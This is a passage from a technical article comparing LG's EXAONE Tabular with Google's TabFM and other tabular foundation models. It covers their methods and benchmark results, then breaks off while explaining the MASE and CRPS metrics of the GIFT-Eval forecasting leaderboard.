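Ten classes are enough for pass and fail but not for a factory that distinguishes 15 types of defect. For such tables LG's software uses error-correcting output codes, which replace one large classification with several small ones. Prior Labs' *many class*, a documentation page for the TabPFN models, describes the same method. It works with any number of classes, but four are enough to show the principle:

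| Defect | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swelling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each test is a separate yes-or-no prediction. For example, test 1 separates leaks and swelling from scratches and dents. If the five predictions for a cell are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, they match no row of the table exactly. The software would predict a dent, because that row is the closest match and differs only in test 1. Two tests would be enough to give four defects different codes, but the three extra tests let the software correct any single wrong prediction.

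This approach takes more time because the network has to run for every test, and more classes require more tests. LG's possible future work includes an output that handles any number of classes. Prior Labs has already raised its limit from 10 classes in TabPFN-2.6 to 160 in TabPFN-3.

### From vectors to a number

The regressor predicts a range of possible values. Suppose the last column of the battery table is the number of charging cycles each cell will survive. The network outputs 999 quantiles for cell D, in steps of 0.1%. The 100th is the number of cycles that D has a 10% chance of falling below, and the 500th is the median. A network usually learns quantiles through a lopsided penalty. For the 90% quantile, the penalty per cycle of error is nine times as large when the prediction is too low as when it is too high.

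The software then sorts the quantiles, in case any are out of order, and reduces them to one number. By default it calculates a trimmed mean over the middle 99.8% of the distribution:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{998}\left(\frac{q_1 + q_{999}}{2} + \sum_{i=2}^{998} q_i\right)$$

EXAONE Tabular predicts the mean rather than the median because TabArena scores regression by root mean squared error, which the mean minimises. If D has an 80% chance of lasting 1,000 cycles and a 20% chance of lasting only 200, the median is 1,000 and the mean is 840. Predicting 1,000 gives a root mean squared error of 358 cycles, while predicting 840 gives 320, even though the cell will never last exactly 840 cycles. A company setting warranty terms would care more about the 20% chance of early failure. The network's 999 quantiles contain that information, but the standard prediction command returns only the mean.

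### One forward pass, or eight?

Descriptions of how EXAONE Tabular makes a prediction use the same terms in different senses. LG AI Research says the model predicts "in a single forward pass", meaning one run of the data through the network, and that it achieved its TabArena rating without ensembling. Eo says it uses an ensemble of eight models, and the software has a setting for the number of ensemble members.

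All eight members are the same network with the same parameters, but each receives a differently prepared copy of the table. LG's documents do not describe the preparation methods individually, but Grabocka's model gives a typical example. Its eight members receive copies with the signs of some numerical columns reversed, the codes for categories rearranged, or the scales altered. These changes should not affect the answer, but in practice they shift each prediction slightly, and averaging cancels some of the error. EXAONE's classifier averages the eight sets of probabilities.

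"Single forward pass" therefore means that each ensemble member processes the table once, so the network runs more than once. "Without ensembling" means only that LG's entry is not one of TabArena's "tuned and ensembled" entries. Its default settings still include the built-in ensemble.

That ensemble probably contributes to the model's rating. When Grabocka ran five table models on TabArena's classification datasets without ensembling, the difference between TabFM and Grabocka's own model was not statistically significant. Part of the usual gaps between models therefore comes from how they average their predictions. But the effect within one model can be small, as cutting Grabocka's ensemble from eight members to one lowered performance by about 1%.

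The regressor has a more elaborate procedure. By default it runs two ensembles, so eight members become sixteen. One ensemble uses the ordinary columns. The other also receives 16 extra columns from a singular value decomposition, a method that finds the blends of columns that capture the most variation. The software then gives each member a weight:

1. It sets aside 20% of the support rows and predicts them from the remaining 80%.
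2. It finds the combination of members that best matches the true values, without allowing negative weights, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It mixes the result with equal weights, $w_e = 0.75\,\hat{w}_e + 0.25/E$, where $\hat{w}_e$ is the best-fitting weight for member $e$ and $E$ is the number of members.

With 16 members, no weight can be below 1.6% or above 76.6%, which limits the damage if the fit is misleading. The procedure runs only if the 20% contains at least 2,000 rows, so a table needs about 10,000 support rows. On smaller tables, all members get equal weights, as they would on a dataset of the median size on TabArena.

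### Tables with too many columns

A production line can have thousands of sensors, but the classifier uses at most 100 columns and the regressor at most 1,024. The two programs use different methods to select which columns to keep.

For a wider table, the classifier runs the network on a sample of up to 512 rows and measures how much information flows from each column to the vector for the label and to the summary tokens. It puts the two measures on the same scale, averages them, and keeps the 100 columns with the highest scores. This method can detect columns that matter only in combination, because the network processes them together. But if the answer depends on small contributions from 300 sensors, the selection drops at least 200 of them. Users cannot switch the selection off.

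The regressor uses a simpler statistical test, which examines one column at a time. It ranks columns by

$$F = \frac{r^2}{1 - r^2}\,(n - 2)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the column and the answer, and $n$ is the number of support rows. The test is fast and requires no extra run of the network. Its weakness is that correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If battery cells last longest at a thickness of 12 mm, and both thinner and thicker ones wear out sooner, the correlation could be close to zero. In a table with several thousand columns, the software might discard thickness even if it were the best predictor. An engineer who knew about such a relationship could add a column for the distance from 12 mm, which would have a strong correlation with lifetime and pass the test.

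### What happens to missing values?

Cell B has no recorded thickness. Eo writes that EXAONE Tabular accepts such gaps "without requiring separate imputation" (a step that fills them with estimates), and that the network's representations reflect whether a value is present. But according to LG AI Research's model card, the software fills each gap with the column's mean. For cell B, that would be 12.15 mm, the average of 11.9 and 12.4 from the other support rows.

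Both descriptions imply that users can submit a table with missing values without imputing them first. But Eo's statement is misleading as a description of how the released software works, because the software imputes the missing values automatically.

Filling a gap with the mean can hide useful information unless the network also receives a signal that the value was missing. Suppose that technicians skip the thickness measurement when a cell is visibly swollen. The gap would then be a strong sign of failure, but a value of 12.15 would make the cell look ordinary. LimiX-2 avoids this by giving every missing value a special vector learned during training. Eo's description implies that EXAONE Tabular preserves the signal in some form, but the model card mentions only the mean. A company whose gaps are informative should therefore add its own column recording whether each value was present,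 which is easy to add and works whether or not the model preserves the signal.

Eo reports that the model ranked second in classification and first in regression on BCCO, a benchmark with many missing values. Those ranks reflect the whole model, so they don't separate how well it handles missing values from its general accuracy.

### Limits on size and use

The most serious technical limit is the number of support rows. With 100,000 rows and 20 columns, attention across rows would have to process 200 billion pairs per layer, 10,000 times as many as with 1,000 rows. Above a set number of support rows, the software uses only a sample of them. A company with millions of inspection records therefore couldn't use all of them in a single prediction, whereas a boosted tree can train on the full set.

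The current software also repeats work. To save memory, it can divide the query rows into groups, but it processes the support rows again for every group and every ensemble member. With eight members and ten groups, it does this 80 times when eight would be enough. LG says the network can already store and reuse these results, but the standard software does not yet use this feature. LG also lists other options for the future, including selecting representative support rows and retrieving only those most relevant to each query.

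If the graphics processor runs out of memory, the program stops with an error and the user has to choose a fix. Users can process smaller groups, which slows prediction but hardly changes the results. They can also reduce the number of ensemble members or support rows, though LG warns that removing support rows reduces accuracy the most. The model can also run on an ordinary processor, but slowly.

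LG intends the model for structured tables, not images, audio, video or raw text, and does not guarantee its accuracy or speed on tables far larger than those LG tested. The licence restricts the released parameters to non-commercial research and education.

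## Is EXAONE Tabular better than Google's TabFM?

EXAONE Tabular is not better than TabFM in general. On TabArena, the two models are practically level at classification, and TabFM is ahead at regression. On larger collections of datasets, TabFM leads at classification and the two are close at regression. EXAONE Tabular's clearest advantage is that it needs much less computing time. Nearly all of these results come from companies that have their own models on the same leaderboards, including LG and Google.

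### How TabFM works

Google trained TabFM only on artificial tables generated by structural causal models, as LG did with EXAONE Tabular. Kong and Das put the number of tables in the hundreds of millions. The tables grew from 2,048 to 16,384 rows during training and had at most 100 columns.

The main difference is that TabFM merges each row into a single vector partway through, while EXAONE Tabular keeps the cells separate. Kong and colleagues describe the steps. TabFM first converts each value $v$ into a set of waves:

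$$\gamma(v) = [\cos(2\pi\omega_1 v),\ \sin(2\pi\omega_1 v),\ \ldots,\ \cos(2\pi\omega_{32} v),\ \sin(2\pi\omega_{32} v)]$$

The model learns the 32 frequencies $\omega$ during training. The low frequencies locate a value roughly, and the high ones separate close values, such as resistances of 30.9 and 31.1 mΩ. Each cell's vector also depends on the values of two nearby columns in the same row.

Attention then alternates between columns and rows. Within a column, 256 intermediate vectors collect information from the support rows, and every cell draws on them. With 10,000 rows, this method compares about 5 million pairs per column, instead of the 100 million needed if every cell attended to every other. Eight summary vectors then collect the information in each row, and TabFM joins them into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Finally, a 24-layer transformer compares these row vectors and outputs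 either class probabilities or a single number.

Swapping two columns slightly changes TabFM's prediction, although the order of columns in a table means nothing. TabFM reduces this effect by averaging over 32 altered copies of the table. Google, like LG, still describes the model as needing a single forward pass.

Kong and colleagues also present two extensions that leave the model's parameters unchanged. One, TabFM+, which Google's June post called TabFM-Ensemble, adds columns to the data in half of its 32 runs, either by multiplying pairs of columns or by combining many. It then combines the runs using weights that are 75% fitted to accuracy on held-out rows and 25% equal, the same mix that EXAONE's regressor uses. Google calculated that TabFM+ raised the TabArena rating by 69 points for classification and 134 for regression.

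In TabFM-Auto, Gemini 3.8 Flash writes a data-preparation program for each dataset and revises it based on its score, for up to 96 attempts or six hours. Gemini added the Reynolds and Strouhal numbers, two standard quantities in fluid dynamics, to a table on aircraft-wing noise. It grouped detailed diagnosis codes into broader chapters in a table of diabetes patients. TabFM-Auto's errors were lower than plain TabFM's on 41 of the 51 datasets, and more than 10% lower on ten of them.

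Those gains may be slightly inflated, because Gemini tuned each program on the training rows of one split, and the same rows later served as test rows in other splits. An engineer could also use a language model in the same way with EXAONE Tabular, so the gains don't show which underlying model is better. The comparisons below use plain TabFM.

### 409 million parameters, or 1.6 billion?

Eo gives TabFM 1.64 billion parameters and calls it over 78 times larger than LG's model. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, which presents a rival model from Amazon, also give 1.6 billion. Google's paper lists 408.7 million, nearly all of them in the 24-layer transformer. The layer sizes in the paper confirm the figure for that part:

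$$24 \times (\underbrace{4 \times 1{,}024^2}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{3 \times 1{,}024 \times 4{,}096}_{\text{feed-forward network}}) \approx 402.7 \text{ million}$$

The larger number is almost exactly four times Google's total, which has two likely explanations. Someone may have mistaken the model's file size for its number of parameters, since a parameter stored at 32-bit precision takes up four bytes and 409 million of them fill about 1.63 billion bytes. Alternatively, Google may have released a larger version than the one in its paper, since doubling the width of every layer would roughly quadruple the number of parameters. The paper calls its model the "400M checkpoint", so other sizes may exist.

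The correct parameter count for the model that Google describes is 409 million, which makes TabFM about 20 times the size of EXAONE Tabular's classifier, not 78 times. LG's point that a small model can compete with a much bigger one does not depend on the higher figure.

### Is regression "on par"?

LG AI Research took these ratings and prediction times from the official TabArena leaderboard. The tree-based models are tuned and ensembled, and the other models use default settings.

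| Model | Classification | Regression | Overall | Seconds per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,759 | 1,883 | 1,755 | 0.605 |
| TabFM | 1,746 | 1,993 | 1,765 | 6.985 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,635 | 1,793 | 1,642 | 0.399 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,574 | 1,672 | 1,569 | 0.151 |
| LightGBM | 1,415 | 1,477 | 1,410 | 2.639 |
| CatBoost | 1,398 | 1,484 | 1,398 | 0.344 |

EXAONE Tabular leads by 13 points in classification here, compared with 11 in the August announcement. Both models are far ahead of the best boosted trees on every task.

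EXAONE Tabular's regression performance is below TabFM's by the leaderboard's measure, although Eo describes it as "on par". Its rating is 110 points lower, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 35%, or wins on between four and five of the 13 regression datasets.

The phrase is easier to defend when the models are compared by the size of their errors. In Google's own TabArena results, TabFM's typical regression error was only about 1% lower than EXAONE Tabular's. The win rate also comes from only 13 datasets. With so few, chance alone would often move the win rate 14 percentage points away from 50% even if the two models were equally good, so EXAONE Tabular's 35% win rate is weak evidence that TabFM is better.

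But if LG counts a 110-point deficit as a tie, it must do the same for its 13-point lead, which it announced as first place.

### One leaderboard, four calculations

Amazon, Google and the Chinese company Bairong have also published TabArena ratings for both models. The table shows EXAONE Tabular's rating minus TabFM's, so a negative number means TabFM is ahead.

| Ratings published by | Entries rated | Classification | Regression | Overall |
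|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | – | +13 | −110 | −10 |
| Kong and colleagues | 67 | −1 | −82 | – |
| Tao and colleagues | 82 to 85 | −4 | −107 | −24 |
| *TabAbax* | 99 | −24 | −107 | −39 |

EXAONE Tabular leads at classification only in LG's figures. None of the four classification gaps is large enough to matter. All four are based on the same 38 datasets, and the growing number of opponents probably explains most of the changes in the gap. The regression gap is more stable, but the four calculations do not confirm it independently, because they use the same 13 datasets.

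Amazon's ratings date from 3 September 2026 and include its own new model, Mitra-v2, which has about 77 million parameters. Mitra-v2 was trained on more varied artificial tables than the first Mitra: 35% come from a standard structural causal model, 35% from a new generator that combines several kinds of mechanism in one graph, and 30% from tree-based programs. Unlike EXAONE Tabular and TabFM, it also trains briefly on each new dataset, for up to 50 steps, and averages eight copies of the resulting model, so "default" means something different for Mitra-v2.

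With the 95% confidence intervals, Amazon's ratings are:

| Model | Classification | Regression | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra-v2 | 1,756 (+120/−78) | 1,986 (+223/−134) | 1,775 (+95/−70) |
| TabFM | 1,755 (+125/−111) | 1,987 (+170/−96) | 1,774 (+99/−95) |
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,751 (+80/−59) | 1,880 (+137/−95) | 1,749 (+71/−55) |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the three models are statistically tied overall and at classification. They acknowledge that EXAONE Tabular's estimated rating is lower at regression, but don't consider the difference proven. This reading is reasonable, and restrained for a company presenting its own model.

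Mitra-v2's rating deserves some caution because Amazon tuned the model's settings while measuring it on TabArena. For example, raising the maximum number of support rows at prediction time from 8,192 to 32,768 added 87.5 points to its regression rating, which moved Mitra-v2 from below EXAONE Tabular to above it. The setting is the same for every dataset, and there is good reason to expect more support rows to help, but some of the gain from such choices may be specific to these 13 datasets.

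The same leaderboard also shows that another of LG's claims is out of date. Eo writes that EXAONE Tabular beat AutoGluon, a system that spends four hours combining many kinds of model, at both classification and regression. This was true of AutoGluon 1.5, but in Amazon's September calculation, the strongest edition of version 1.6 was 10 points ahead of EXAONE Tabular at classification and almost 200 ahead at regression.

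### TabFM wins by more

In Google's calculation, TabFM and EXAONE Tabular have almost equal classification ratings, at 1,768.6 and 1,768.0, but TabFM does better on every other measure. It had the lowest error of all the entries on the equivalent of 5.5 datasets, compared with 3.0 for EXAONE Tabular. Its typical error was 5% lower than EXAONE Tabular's, and its improvability, for which lower is better, was 6.1%, compared with 9.5%.

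TabFM had lower improvability than EXAONE Tabular in Amazon's calculation (6.3% against 10.0%) and Bairong's (7.4% against 11.2%), as well as in Google's figures. By this measure, TabFM is the better classifier.

In the direct comparison in Google's paper, TabFM had lower error than EXAONE Tabular on 65.7% of the test splits across all 51 datasets. If ratings described each pairing exactly, that win rate would imply a gap of about 113 points, but the published overall gaps range from 10 to 39. This is partly because small datasets have more splits, so they count for more in the 65.7%. Ratings also reflect results against the whole field, and EXAONE Tabular must do relatively better against the other entries than against TabFM. LG's results are consistent with this, since Eo reports that EXAONE Tabular won 65% to 92% of its comparisons with each foundation model except TabFM.

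For a company choosing only between these two models, the direct comparison is more useful than the ratings. That comparison favors TabFM, but it comes from Google, TabFM's developer.

### How much cheaper is EXAONE Tabular?

EXAONE Tabular takes 0.605 seconds per 1,000 predictions on TabArena, and TabFM takes 6.985, about 11.5 times as long. A factory that checks a million battery cells a day would need about 10 minutes of computing with LG's model and almost two hours with Google's. EXAONE Tabular also prepares faster before its first prediction, taking 5.79 seconds per 1,000 rows compared with TabFM's 38.81.

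Averaging probably accounts for much of this difference. Dividing the prediction times by the number of runs, 32 for TabFM and eight for EXAONE's classifier, suggests that a single run of TabFM takes only about three times as long as one of EXAONE Tabular. TabFM has 20 times as many parameters, but merging the rows greatly reduces its computation. Users who need speed could average fewer runs of TabFM, as Google did with eight while searching for TabFM-Auto's programs, but they would probably lose some accuracy.

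TabArena's times also come from the hardware each developer used, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the research team of the company Neuralk-AI on its own table models. The exact ratio of 11.5 is therefore uncertain, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Amazon also found in the stored results that TabFM's preparation took up to 5,886 seconds on some datasets, well over the one-hour limit Amazon kept to for Mitra-v2. TabFM's rating therefore reflects more computation than its rivals used. On a typical test split, EXAONE Tabular takes seconds, TabFM takes two to three minutes, and Mitra-v2 takes nine to ten minutes.

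TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and CatBoost are also accurate and predict faster than EXAONE Tabular, though CatBoost needs long tuning first. LG claims that no model on the leaderboard was both faster and more accurate than EXAONE Tabular, and the August figures support this.

### Larger collections of datasets

Both models also have results on three collections much larger than TabArena. Each pair of numbers in the table gives TabFM's score first and EXAONE Tabular's second. Higher is better in every row, but scores are not comparable between rows.

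| Collection | Tested by | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCCO (106 and 50 datasets) | LG | 0.799 / 0.792 | 0.792 / 0.799 |
| TALENT (188 and 100) | LG | 0.863 / 0.857 | 0.733 / 0.736 |
| TALENT (173 and 89), fewer support rows | Amazon | 1,519 / 1,433 | 1,480 / 1,467 |
| TALENT (173 and 89), more support rows | Amazon | 1,529 / 1,501 | 1,530 / 1,533 |
| BeyondArena (98 and 44) | Public leaderboard | 1,295 / 1,246 | 1,234 / 1,248 |

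TabFM leads at classification in all five rows, and EXAONE Tabular leads narrowly at regression in four. LG's TabArena figures show the opposite pattern, with EXAONE Tabular ahead at classification and TabFM ahead at regression.

That evidence includes LG's own tests. Eo reports them openly but does not name the metrics used, so the size of the gaps between scores is hard to interpret. The two BCCO results are also exact mirror images of each other, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

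Amazon's test is more informative because Tao and colleagues describe its design in detail. TALENT divides each dataset into 64% training rows, 16% validation rows and 20% test rows. Developers normally use validation rows to choose a model's settings. EXAONE Tabular and TabFM have no settings to choose this way, so developers usually add the validation rows to the support rows. Other models in the comparison did not use validation rows as support rows. Amazon therefore ran the test twice, once with only the training rows as support rows and once with the validation rows included. Each model made its predictions with 15 random seeds.

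Losing the validation rows hurt EXAONE Tabular more than TabFM. Its accuracy on datasets with up to ten classes fell by 0.36 percentage points on average, while TabFM's fell by 0.20. Its typical regression error rose by 3.2%, and TabFM's by 1.8%. Its rating across all tasks fell by 67 points, and TabFM's by 25. This is a small reason to prefer TabFM if a company has few labelled examples. It also shows how much benchmark scores can depend on the choice of support rows, which moved LG's model from just below TabFM to far below it.

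With the validation rows, the overall ratings were 1,528 for TabFM, 1,519 for EXAONE Tabular and 1,490 for Mitra-v2. Without those rows, TabFM scored 1,503, EXAONE Tabular 1,452 and Mitra-v2 1,480. The confidence intervals extend about 50 to 70 points in each direction and overlap in both cases, so Amazon again calls the three models statistically indistinguishable. TabFM ranked first even though it could not run on the 12 datasets with more than ten classes and received substitute results for them.

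EXAONE Tabular has a practical advantage on those 12 datasets because its software can handle more than ten classes. But with only the training rows, its rating there was 1,770, lower than TabPFN-3's 1,850 and Mitra-v2's 2,070.

*TabAbax* includes an October 2026 copy of the BeyondArena leaderboard, where TabFM is also ahead of EXAONE Tabular overall. Some BeyondArena datasets test predictions about later periods or new groups, not just random rows. On the rating scale, XGBoost with default settings is set at 1,000 points.

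These collections contain several times as many datasets as TabArena, though some datasets may appear in more than one collection, so they are not fully separate tests. LG, Amazon and the BeyondArena leaderboard all rank TabFM above EXAONE Tabular at classification. The wider evidence therefore slightly favors Google's model on the task where the August announcement claimed first place.

### ScoringBench and predicted distributions

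LG also reports first place on ScoringBench, which has 102 regression datasets. The benchmark uses $R^2$ to measure how well a model predicts a single number, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to measure how well it predicts a whole distribution of possible values. A lower CRPS means the distribution fits the outcome better. ScoringBench ranks 51 entries on each dataset and averages the ranks.

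| Model | Average rank, $R^2$ | Average rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.75 | 6.07 |
| TabPFN-3 | 10.03 | 6.16 |
| TabICLv2 | 15.99 | 11.88 |
| CatBoost | 33.52 | 34.62 |
| XGBoost | 38.83 | 38.76 |

The lead over TabPFN-3 is clear on $R^2$ but tiny on CRPS, where it averages 0.09 places per dataset, or about nine places in total over 102 datasets. Slightly better results for TabPFN-3 on a handful of tables could reverse the CRPS order.

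TabFM was apparently not among the 51 entries in ScoringBench. LG AI Research lists every model family that appears in both its TabArena table and ScoringBench, and TabFM appears only in the TabArena table. ScoringBench therefore provides no evidence that EXAONE Tabular is better than TabFM.

EXAONE Tabular outputs quantiles that describe a whole distribution of possible values, while the TabFM model in Google's paper outputs one number. A company using TabFM would need some other method to estimate the chance that a battery cell will fail within 300 charging cycles.

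### Different weaknesses

Neuralk-AI built a set of artificial tables to find out where table models fail. Each table has 2,000 rows and a known best possible accuracy. *Seldon TFM family* reports results for both EXAONE Tabular and TabFM, and the two models differ most on a task called parity. The table has eight yes-or-no columns, and the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. Any seven columns contain no information about the label, so a model has to combine all eight. Neuralk flipped some labels at random, so the best possible accuracy was 95.4%. TabFM reached 93.8%, while EXAONE Tabular got about 51%, which is no better than guessing.

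TabFM also did better when the label switched back and forth many times as one value increased. Compared with an easy version of the task, TabFM lost 4.6% of its accuracy and EXAONE Tabular lost 9.6%. Converting values into waves probably helps. Neuralk's Seldon models use a similar method and lost 4% or less, while TabICLv2, which does not, lost 47%.

EXAONE Tabular was better than TabFM at ignoring useless columns. When Neuralk added 500 columns of noise, EXAONE Tabular's accuracy fell by 0.3%, the smallest loss of the ten models, while TabFM's fell by 1.3%. This ability is likely to matter more in a factory than parity, which is rare in real data. But each of these results comes from a single artificial table, and Neuralk's own Seldon-Mini ranked first on the set overall.

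### The current order on TabArena

By October 2026, neither LG nor Google was near the top of the leaderboard. *TabAbax* reprints the ratings of 99 entries from that month, of which these are the first eleven:

| Place | Model | Overall | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| 2 | LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| 3 | Kumo-Tabular-Medium | 1,898 | 1,873 | 2,250 |
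| 4 | TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| 5 | Kumo-Tabular-Small | 1,797 | 1,776 | 2,118 |
| 6 | TabFM | 1,781 | 1,778 | 2,003 |
| 7 | Causilo | 1,780 | 1,770 | 2,039 |
| 8 | TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,772 | 1,780 | 1,950 |
| 9 | Mitra-v2 | 1,761 | 1,757 | 1,988 |
| 10 | EXAONE Tabular | 1,742 | 1,754 | 1,896 |
| 11 | TabAbax | 1,676 | 1,647 | 2,024 |

EXAONE Tabular's classification rating had dropped only slightly since August, from 1,760 to 1,754, but its rank had fallen from first to tenth. It was 175 points behind LimiX-2, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 27% against that model. That gap is much larger than any between EXAONE Tabular and TabFM in classification.

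Bairong's own model, TabAbax, is eleventh overall but seventh at regression, ahead of TabFM and EXAONE Tabular. It has only about 30 million parameters, so a model doesn't need to be as large as TabFM to match its regression performance. Bairong started from TabICLv2 and changed the generator of artificial tables and the part of the network that processes cells before merging them into rows. To separate the effects, it also trained a version with only the new generator. That version scored 228 points higher than TabICLv2 at regression, and the new network design added another 108. At classification, the generator added 12 points and the network design added 64.

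Kong and colleagues suggest that TabFM is good at regression because of its wave encoding of numbers. Bairong's new design, which includes the same kind of encoding, improved regression, but better artificial tables improved it twice as much. The encoding is therefore probably only part of the explanation. A direct test would require a version of TabFM without the encoding, which Google has not published.

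By 16 November 2026, the leaderboard had changed again and had 109 entries. According to *Seldon TFM family*, an updated LimiX-2 led with a rating of about 1,998, and Kumo-Tabular had about 1,971. Neuralk's new models, Seldon (1,904) and Seldon-Mini, were fourth and seventh. If the older models kept their October order, EXAONE Tabular was around twelfth. Seldon beat TabFM in more than half of their direct comparisons, both on TabArena and on two other collections.

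Seldon and Seldon-Mini took these places on the official leaderboard, which marks both entries as verified, so Neuralk's commercial interest matters less here than in its own tests. Seldon-Mini has 27 million parameters, slightly more than EXAONE Tabular. LG was right that a model of this size can compete with much larger ones, but by November Neuralk's Seldon-Mini was a stronger example than EXAONE Tabular.

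## How does GIFT-Eval rank forecasting models?

GIFT-Eval ranks forecasting models by their average place across 97 tests. LG's claim for EXAONE Forecast rests on this leaderboard, which Salesforce's AI researchers introduced in 2024. A model's position depends on its accuracy, the mix of tests, and which other models have entered. Developers run the tests themselves and choose their model's category.

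### The 97 settings

GIFT-Eval has 23 datasets with about 144,000 time series from seven domains (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, *GIFT-EVAL*, 2024). The series are sampled at ten frequencies, from every ten seconds to once a year. Each combination of dataset, frequency and forecast length is a separate setting. The electricity dataset, for example, has eight: short, medium and long forecasts of both 15-minute and hourly data, and short forecasts of daily and weekly data.

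Salesforce counts 24 datasets in the leaderboard's introduction, *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard*, but 28 in a blog post. It probably got 28 by counting the six parts of M4, a collection from a 2018 forecasting competition, separately. The 97 settings are the same in both counts.

For hourly data, a short forecast covers 48 hours. Medium and long forecasts are 10 and 15 times as long, or 20 and 30 days. In total, GIFT-Eval has 55 short settings, 21 medium and 21 long.

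TabArena splits its tables at random, but a forecasting test has to use data from after the training period. GIFT-Eval therefore reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing and divides it into non-overlapping windows, each as long as the forecast. The model predicts one window, then receives the true values and predicts the next. The 97 settings contain 371,330 forecast windows, according to *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a forecasting system built around a language model.

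Every setting counts equally, however many series it contains, so the domains have very unequal influence:

| Domain | Time series | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2,036 | 32 |
| Web and cloud computing | 3,524 | 20 |
| Nature | 32,618 | 15 |
| Transport | 1,341 | 15 |
| Economics and finance | 99,974 | 6 |
| Healthcare | 1,036 | 5 |
| Sales | 3,717 | 4 |

The economics and finance domain has 69% of the series but 6% of the settings. Energy has a third of the settings, and half of those come from readings of two electricity transformers. Sales forecasting, one of the uses LG advertises, has only four settings, so a model could do badly on all of them and still rank first.

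The mix of forecast lengths can also change which model ranks first. In the 2024 results, PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, came first over all 97 settings with an average rank of about 5.7, where lower is better. The foundation model Moirai-large had about 6.0. Moirai-large was ahead on short forecasts (5.40 against 6.87), but PatchTST was ahead on medium forecasts (4.00 against 6.76) and long ones (4.43 against 6.76).

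TimesFM and Chronos, two other foundation models, fell much further behind on long forecasts. Aksu and colleagues attribute this to the way both models predict a few steps, treat those predictions as data, and then predict the next few from them. Small early errors grow with each repetition.

### MASE: how far off is the forecast?

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares a forecast's error with that of a very simple rule, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. For monthly air conditioner sales, the rule predicts that this July will match last July. If $y_t$ is the true value at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast, $T$ the last known time, $H$ the number of steps to predict and $m$ the length of a season (12 for monthly data), then

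$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

MASE divides the forecast's average error by the average error the seasonal rule would have made on past data. Suppose monthly sales have differed from those of the same month a year earlier by an average of 10 units, and a model's forecasts are off by 7 units on average. The MASE is 7/10, or 0.7.

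The division removes the units, so a store that sells ten air conditioners a month and a manufacturer that sells 10,000 can count equally. But a model can have a MASE below 1 without beating the seasonal rule over the test period, because the denominator comes from earlier data. If the market became unpredictable, every method would have a high MASE. Chen and colleagues' system had a MASE of 29.9 on daily COVID-19 deaths, yet it ranked 16th of 134 entries. Deaths early in those series were probably so low and steady that the denominator was tiny.

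The 2024 paper used a different measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the true value. MAPE can fail when the true value is zero, as the forecasting software company Nixtla notes in its documentation, and values close to zero are also a problem. On one set of taxi data, a model called FlowState had a MAPE of about 1.2 trillion but an unremarkable MASE of 0.55, according to *ADD tempo ensemble*, a change to the leaderboard proposed by the user idevede. Salesforce replaced MAPE with MASE in about November 2024, judging by the file history of its *GIFT-Eval*.

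### CRPS: how good is the whole distribution?

MASE judges only one number per time step, the median of the model's prediction. A company deciding how much stock to hold also needs to know how high demand might go. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which ScoringBench also uses, covers the whole predicted distribution. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the true outcome, then

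$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 0 when $z$ is below the true outcome $y$ and 1 when $z$ is at or above it, which is the curve a perfectly certain and correct forecast would have. The CRPS measures the squared gap between that curve and the predicted one. When the forecast is a single value with complete certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

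Most models output a set of quantiles and not a full curve, so GIFT-Eval uses an approximation. For each quantile level $\tau$, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, it computes a lopsided penalty of the kind that trains models such as EXAONE Tabular's regressor:

$$\ell_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} 2\tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ 2(1-\tau)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the predicted quantile. It then adds up the penalties over all series and time steps in the setting, divides by the sum of the true values (ignoring any minus signs), and averages over the quantile levels.

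Here are two invented forecasts of next month's sales, with only three quantiles to keep the arithmetic short. Each score is the average penalty before division by the true value.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Score if sales are 105 | Score if sales are 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 100 | 110 | 3.0 | 44.7 |
| Wide | 60 | 100 | 140 | 7.0 | 28.7 |

The two forecasts have the same median, so they get the same MASE whatever sales turn out to be. The narrow forecast gets a better CRPS than the other when sales are close to 100, and a worse one when they aren't, because it was overconfident.

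CRPS also weights the series in a setting differently from MASE, which scales each series by its own past errors, so a slow-selling product counts as much as a bestseller. In GIFT-Eval's version of CRPS, products with large sales figures dominate the two sums.

### Combining 97 results into one

The leaderboard summarises the settings in two ways. The first uses the size of the errors. It divides a model's MASE in each setting by the seasonal rule's MASE in the same setting, which corrects for test periods that were hard for everyone, and takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios:

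$$G = \left(\prod_{s=1}^{97} \frac{\text{MASE}_s}{\text{MASE}_s^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/97}$$

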